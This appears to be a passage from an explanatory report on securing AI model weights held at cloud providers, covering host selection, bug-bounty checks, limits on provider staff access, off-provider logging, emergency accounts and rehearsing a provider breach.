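A lab can decide which hosts get which models. It could keep an unreleased model at its most secure site and spread only its older models widely. It could also reserve machines at a backup host without storing the weights there. Sending a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes, so the lab could wait for an outage before copying the weights. But idle AI chips are expensive, and a lab short of computing power will want to use every machine it rents.

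Before signing with a new cloud provider, a lab can ask whether it pays outsiders to report security flaws. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud that did, Together, while Azure and Google Cloud pay six-figure sums for the most serious reports. A lab can also ask whether a neocloud belongs to Nvidia's program for early warning of unpublished flaws, and whether it rents any of its machines from another company.

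A lab can ask its provider to limit how long the provider's staff have access to the lab's systems, give the lab a say each time they use that access, and promptly report any break-in, including one at the provider's own suppliers. The lab should also have the provider send access logs directly to storage the provider doesn't control, so that an intruder who later takes over the control plane can't erase those copies.

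If a lab's identity provider fails, its engineers may be locked out just when they need to cancel stolen credentials. A few emergency accounts that don't depend on the provider would let them back in. But attackers can target these accounts too. The intruder at 1Password tried to use a second identity provider as a back door. The lab should lock the emergency credentials away and set an alarm for any use. For access to the model weights, it could require approval from both the outside identity provider and a system of its own, so that a forged token wouldn't be enough.

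**Rehearsing a provider breach.** The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked incident-response plans third among AI security measures for cost-effectiveness. Irregular, which employs several of the paper's contributors, sells security services to labs and could benefit from such advice, but a basic exercise costs little. In one scenario, a host calls to report that someone has controlled its management systems for an unknown period. Staff would have to list every model and credential on that host, sign in without the usual identity provider, cancel the credentials and move customers elsewhere. The exercise should allow for the host's first account being wrong or incomplete, as Fireworks AI's first notice to Notion was. Staff should also decide what to do if the weights have been stolen, since the lab can't reverse that theft by replacing credentials.
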